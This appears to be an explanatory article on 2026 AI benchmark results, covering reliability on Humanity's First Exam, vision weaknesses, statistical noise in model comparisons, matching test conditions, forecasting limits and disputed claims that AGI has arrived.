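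These are the scores of the top three models. The last column shows what they would have scored if their mistakes had been spread at random.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right every time | Right every time if mistakes were random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |

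All three did much better than they would have if their mistakes had been spread at random, so the mistakes must have clustered in a few families. By the usual formula, Astra's roughly 72 wrong answers out of 3,264 all fell in between 11 and 15 of the 136 families. Astra is therefore close to perfect on most of these tasks and unreliable on a few. Users can tolerate that more easily than mistakes that could turn up anywhere, as long as they can find out which tasks are affected.

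The top five models averaged 85.8%. All five scored 100% on a more generous measure that gives credit for solving a family at least once. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models got 18.6%.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) looked for the hardest set of questions on which a model scores 100%, using six sets of mathematics questions that range from single operations to high-school problems. This shows how difficult tasks can get before a model stops being perfectly reliable. Humanity's First Exam instead measures how often models make mistakes on tasks that are meant to be easy.

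Small error rates matter most in long tasks. Rojas points out that a model with 96–98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step jobs. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time and can't correct its mistakes would fail a 23-step job about half the time.

### Would people do better?

According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, while the best models scored 96–98%.

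The team kept only questions that at least three of the four raters got right and at least one model got wrong. This should have favoured people, because it raises the human average and lowers the scores of any models with similar weaknesses. The newest models still scored higher than the raters on average. The two averages aren't perfectly comparable, because the models also answered the variations, and four raters are far from a representative sample of adults.

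There doesn't seem to be a human score for answering all 16 correctly. A person who made random mistakes 9.2% of the time would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do much better, since their mistakes presumably cluster too, but nobody knows whether they would beat Astra's 92.4%. The exam therefore shows that models aren't perfectly reliable, but it doesn't show whether they are less reliable than people.

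The choice of questions could also affect the models' ranking. The five models used to select questions included two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weak spots with their predecessors, the exam favors OpenAI's models, which took the top two places. Some questions may not reflect a real weakness. Five models with four tries each have 20 chances to fail, so a question that every model gets right 95% of the time would still have about a 64% chance of qualifying.

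### Vision is the weakest track

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths account for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. The 73% figure partly reflects the make-up of the exam, since 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Even after allowing for this, models were at least about twice as likely to get an image question wrong as a text question.

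Giving models more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text and symbols. One likely explanation is that when a model misreads a picture at the start, it then reasons from the wrong facts.

*TuringSpace* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested models on interactive puzzles like the CAPTCHAs that websites use to keep out bots, and sorted the failures by cause. Perception caused 57.1% of them, most often because a model misjudged depth. Reasoning caused 35.5%, and in the remaining 7.4% the model skipped a step it needed to see. Many of the puzzles show a new picture after every move, so a model can check its work, but perception errors still caused 85 of the 129 failures on those puzzles.

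Track names can be misleading here too. Perception errors caused 35 of the 63 failures on the puzzles that require the model to mentally rotate, fold or cut an object, although that sounds like a test of reasoning.

Vision also consists of several abilities. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models on visual questions confirmed to be solvable by people. With three tries at each question, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 65.6%, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max at 63.9%. Astra scored 83.4% at telling apart fine details but only 31.7% at grounding (locating a described thing in the image). Grounding was the weakest category for all eight models.

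GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on Humanity's First Exam, while its predecessor scored 65.6% on the vision test here, even though both tests use questions that people can solve. The newer model may see better, but the difference in questions probably matters more. Tasks that are all easy for people can vary enormously in difficulty for a model, so a vision score is hard to interpret without knowing what was in the test.

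### Other profiles of 2026 models

Several dashboards also split results by ability, though their tracks are broader than the cognitive frameworks' tracks. The Center for AI Safety ranks models separately on text, vision and risky behaviour, and runs the tests itself to keep them the same for every model. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sorts the nine tests in its index into knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reviews AI's 2025 results under headings including images, speech, reasoning and robotics.

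Entrants in the contest for DeepMind's five faculties could run their tests on a range of frontier models through Kaggle's Community Benchmarks platform, but nobody appears to have combined the results into a profile across all five. The shift-scheduling scores in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* cover only one part of executive functions, and all the models in it came out in April 2026 or earlier.

The table in Journal du Net's article *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* may be the most useful profile of two leading models, both released in September 2026. Tests run under identical conditions are rare, so the article uses only results from comparable set-ups and adds four independent benchmarks.

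| Skill | Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific research | Terminal-Bench Science | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Coding as an agent | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Office automation | AutomationBench | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Expert questions, with tools | Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Using a computer | OSWorld 2 | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| Business tasks as an agent | AA-Briefcase | 1562 | 1662 |
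| Mixed abilities | LiveBench | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| Visual puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 | 95% | 90% |
| Web development | Arena WebDev | 1797 | 1762 |

Astra leads on five rows and Fable on four. The two models tied on Artificial Analysis's overall index that month, so a buyer can learn far more from the separate scores than from the total. But readers need to be careful with the labels here too. Astra is well ahead in science in the table, while TRT Haber reports that Fable did better at scientific computing in the tests behind the index. Both results could be right if the tests measured different parts of science.

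None of these comparisons appears to give a percentile among a representative sample of adults, which is what Burnell and colleagues want. Humanity's First Exam and *HumanSightBench* checked that people could solve the questions, the scheduling test compared results with the best possible schedule, and the dashboards mostly rank models against one another.

### Comparing two models

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon in November to take first place on Artificial Analysis's index, with a score of 65. Carbon leads on Humanity's First Exam, with 80.5% to Claude's 73.7%. Both results could be right, because most of the exam's questions involve images and the index has no separate vision track.

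Carbon's lead on the exam may not exceed the noise, though. Kelly and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of each score by recalculating the score 10,000 times, each time using 136 families drawn at random with repeats allowed. They draw whole families because four similar questions carry less information than four unrelated ones. A simpler calculation, which treats every family as passed or failed, gives a range of about 74–87% for Carbon and 66–81% for Fable.

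Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) uses a rule under which one model beats another only if their 95% ranges don't overlap. By that rule, Carbon and Fable are tied. The rule is stricter than necessary because both models answered the same questions, so an evaluator can compare them family by family.

The scores correspond to about 109 families for Carbon and 100 for Fable. Suppose Carbon alone passed 13 families, Fable alone passed four, and their results matched on the rest. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. But if Carbon alone passed 29 and Fable alone passed 20, the lead would still be nine families, and a lead at least that large would happen by chance about 25% of the time. The overall scores don't show which case is closer to the truth.

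By the same reasoning, some gaps in the September table are more reliable than others. The gap on AutomationBench is ten points, and Artificial Analysis found a similar gap on its own version, which has 657 workflows. With that many tasks, the margin of error for a difference is about five points. The gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is 2.1 points, and distinguishing it from chance would take about 4,300 tasks per model if the two sets of results were unrelated.

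Comparing models on many tracks makes it more likely that some gaps are due to chance. If two equally good models take ten unrelated tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one difference will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Anyone who picks out the biggest gap in a profile should therefore require stronger evidence for it, such as a second test of the same ability.

#### Matching the conditions

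More questions won't make a comparison fair if the models worked under different conditions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes a score as the joint product of a model, a version of a benchmark, a prompt, a budget for computation and a judge. In simplified form,

score = f(ability; test version, prompt, budget, judge) + error.

An evaluator comparing the ability of two models has to keep everything after the semicolon the same for both, or show how much any difference matters.

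Comparisons between models should account for thinking time. According to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on a subset of the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes per task, while its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra was both better and faster, so these two are easy to compare. The September table lists Fable's score as 72.9% but doesn't give a time. If Fable needed twice as long as Astra, most users would prefer Astra despite its slightly lower score. Evaluators can give both models the same time limit or, better, report scores at several limits, since one model may be ahead at five minutes and behind at an hour.

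Tools can also affect scores. Fable's 7.8-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam is too large to be noise on a test of about 2,500 questions, but it could come from better search software. Humanity's First Exam avoids this problem by allowing no tools, so its scores measure models rather than products. A product that could zoom in on an image or count letters with a short program might do considerably better. The surrounding software can matter more than the choice of model, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

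Even identical prompts can be unfair, because a prompt may happen to suit one model. Testing both models on several wordings is a reasonable solution. When an AI model grades the answers, the choice of grader also matters. Costa cites evidence that changing it can change the scores of the same answers. Costa also wants people to be tested under the same conditions as the models, including the time allowed.

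#### Peak and consistent performance

The ranking of two models can also reverse depending on whether an evaluator rewards occasional or consistent success. In a hypothetical example, Model A always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and always gets the other 10% wrong, while Model B has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly.

| | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times |
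| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 95% | Over 99.9% | 81% |

Model B looks better on an ordinary benchmark, and better still if it gets several tries. Model A is better for a user who needs the same job done correctly every day and can avoid the 10% of tasks that Model A can't do. A profile should therefore state which kind of success each score measures. *HumanSightBench* counts success within three tries, so Astra's 31.7% on grounding would probably be lower on a single try.

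### Training, forecasts and claims about AGI

Profiles are most clearly useful for finding weaknesses to fix. *TuringSpace* found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 56 more failures than GPT-6 Astra and that perception errors accounted for 39 of those 56, so a developer trying to close the gap could start with vision. But training on a weakness can contaminate the test that revealed it, which is partly why Google keeps 432 of the exam's 544 questions private.

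Forecasting is much harder. Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public data up to August 2026 and concluded that the data couldn't support a forecast without strong extra assumptions. Of 62 selected systems, only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. METR's programme alone produced 73% of the results in the audit, so most of the numerical evidence wasn't independent.

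Changes to the tests also disrupt trends. Seven systems had time horizons on both the old and new versions of METR's test, and a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A forecaster who combined the two sets of results without adjusting for this would mistake a change in the test for faster progress. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in the relationship between two versions would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both. A forecast of ten tracks would face this problem on each track.

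People also use individual scores to argue that AGI has arrived or is far away. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said he thought it had. The AGI Society points out that neither named a definition or a test. People can cite Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath to support the claim or its 31.7% on grounding to dispute it, but neither score alone is enough to show whether AGI has arrived.

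The business professor Ethan Mollick's term "jagged AGI" fits the scores more closely. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* explains it as superhuman ability in some areas and unreliability in others. The term doesn't specify how uneven a system's abilities can be while still counting as "general".

Failures at simple tasks are also poor evidence that AGI is far away, because they may not last. Kelly and colleagues chose their questions in May and June 2026 because models sometimes failed them, and by November the best model answered nearly 98% correctly on a single try. Some of that improvement is expected when questions are chosen for earlier failures.

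### Simple mistakes and famous theorems

Models that make simple mistakes can also solve mathematical problems that people couldn't solve for decades. Kelly and colleagues mention AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that an internal OpenAI model produced the proof and that GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, formalised and checked it. Combining one model's strengths with another's weaknesses would be misleading, but the contrast also appears within single models. Gemini 4 Carbon was inconsistent on about a fifth of the easy families, yet a headline alongside Faisal's article credits it with settling the three-dimensional case of the Hadwiger conjecture, a 69-year-old geometry problem.

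The gaps may show that these models are not yet general. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues requires versatility as well as proficiency, so excelling at proofs doesn't make up for being unable to find things in a picture. The gaps also matter in practice. Kelly and colleagues argue that many automated jobs suit AI only if people can be confident that it will finish them without failures.

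The other reading is that human-like balance is the wrong measure of usefulness and risk. A model that finds a new proof is useful to a mathematician even if it can't count coffee mugs. A model with an uneven profile can also be dangerous. Digitalic reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. PYMNTS reports that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox.

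Both readings are reasonable, and which one applies depends largely on whether someone can check the result. A model that finds a proof on only 1% of independent tries has a 63% chance of finding it within 100 tries and over 99% within 500, and a proof checker can discard the failures. An attacker trying to break into a computer system can often retry in the same way. When an assistant books travel or handles medical records without supervision, no one checks its work first, so each mistake may do harm before anyone notices. A test for dangerous abilities should therefore measure whether a model can ever succeed, and a test for unsupervised work should measure how often it fails.
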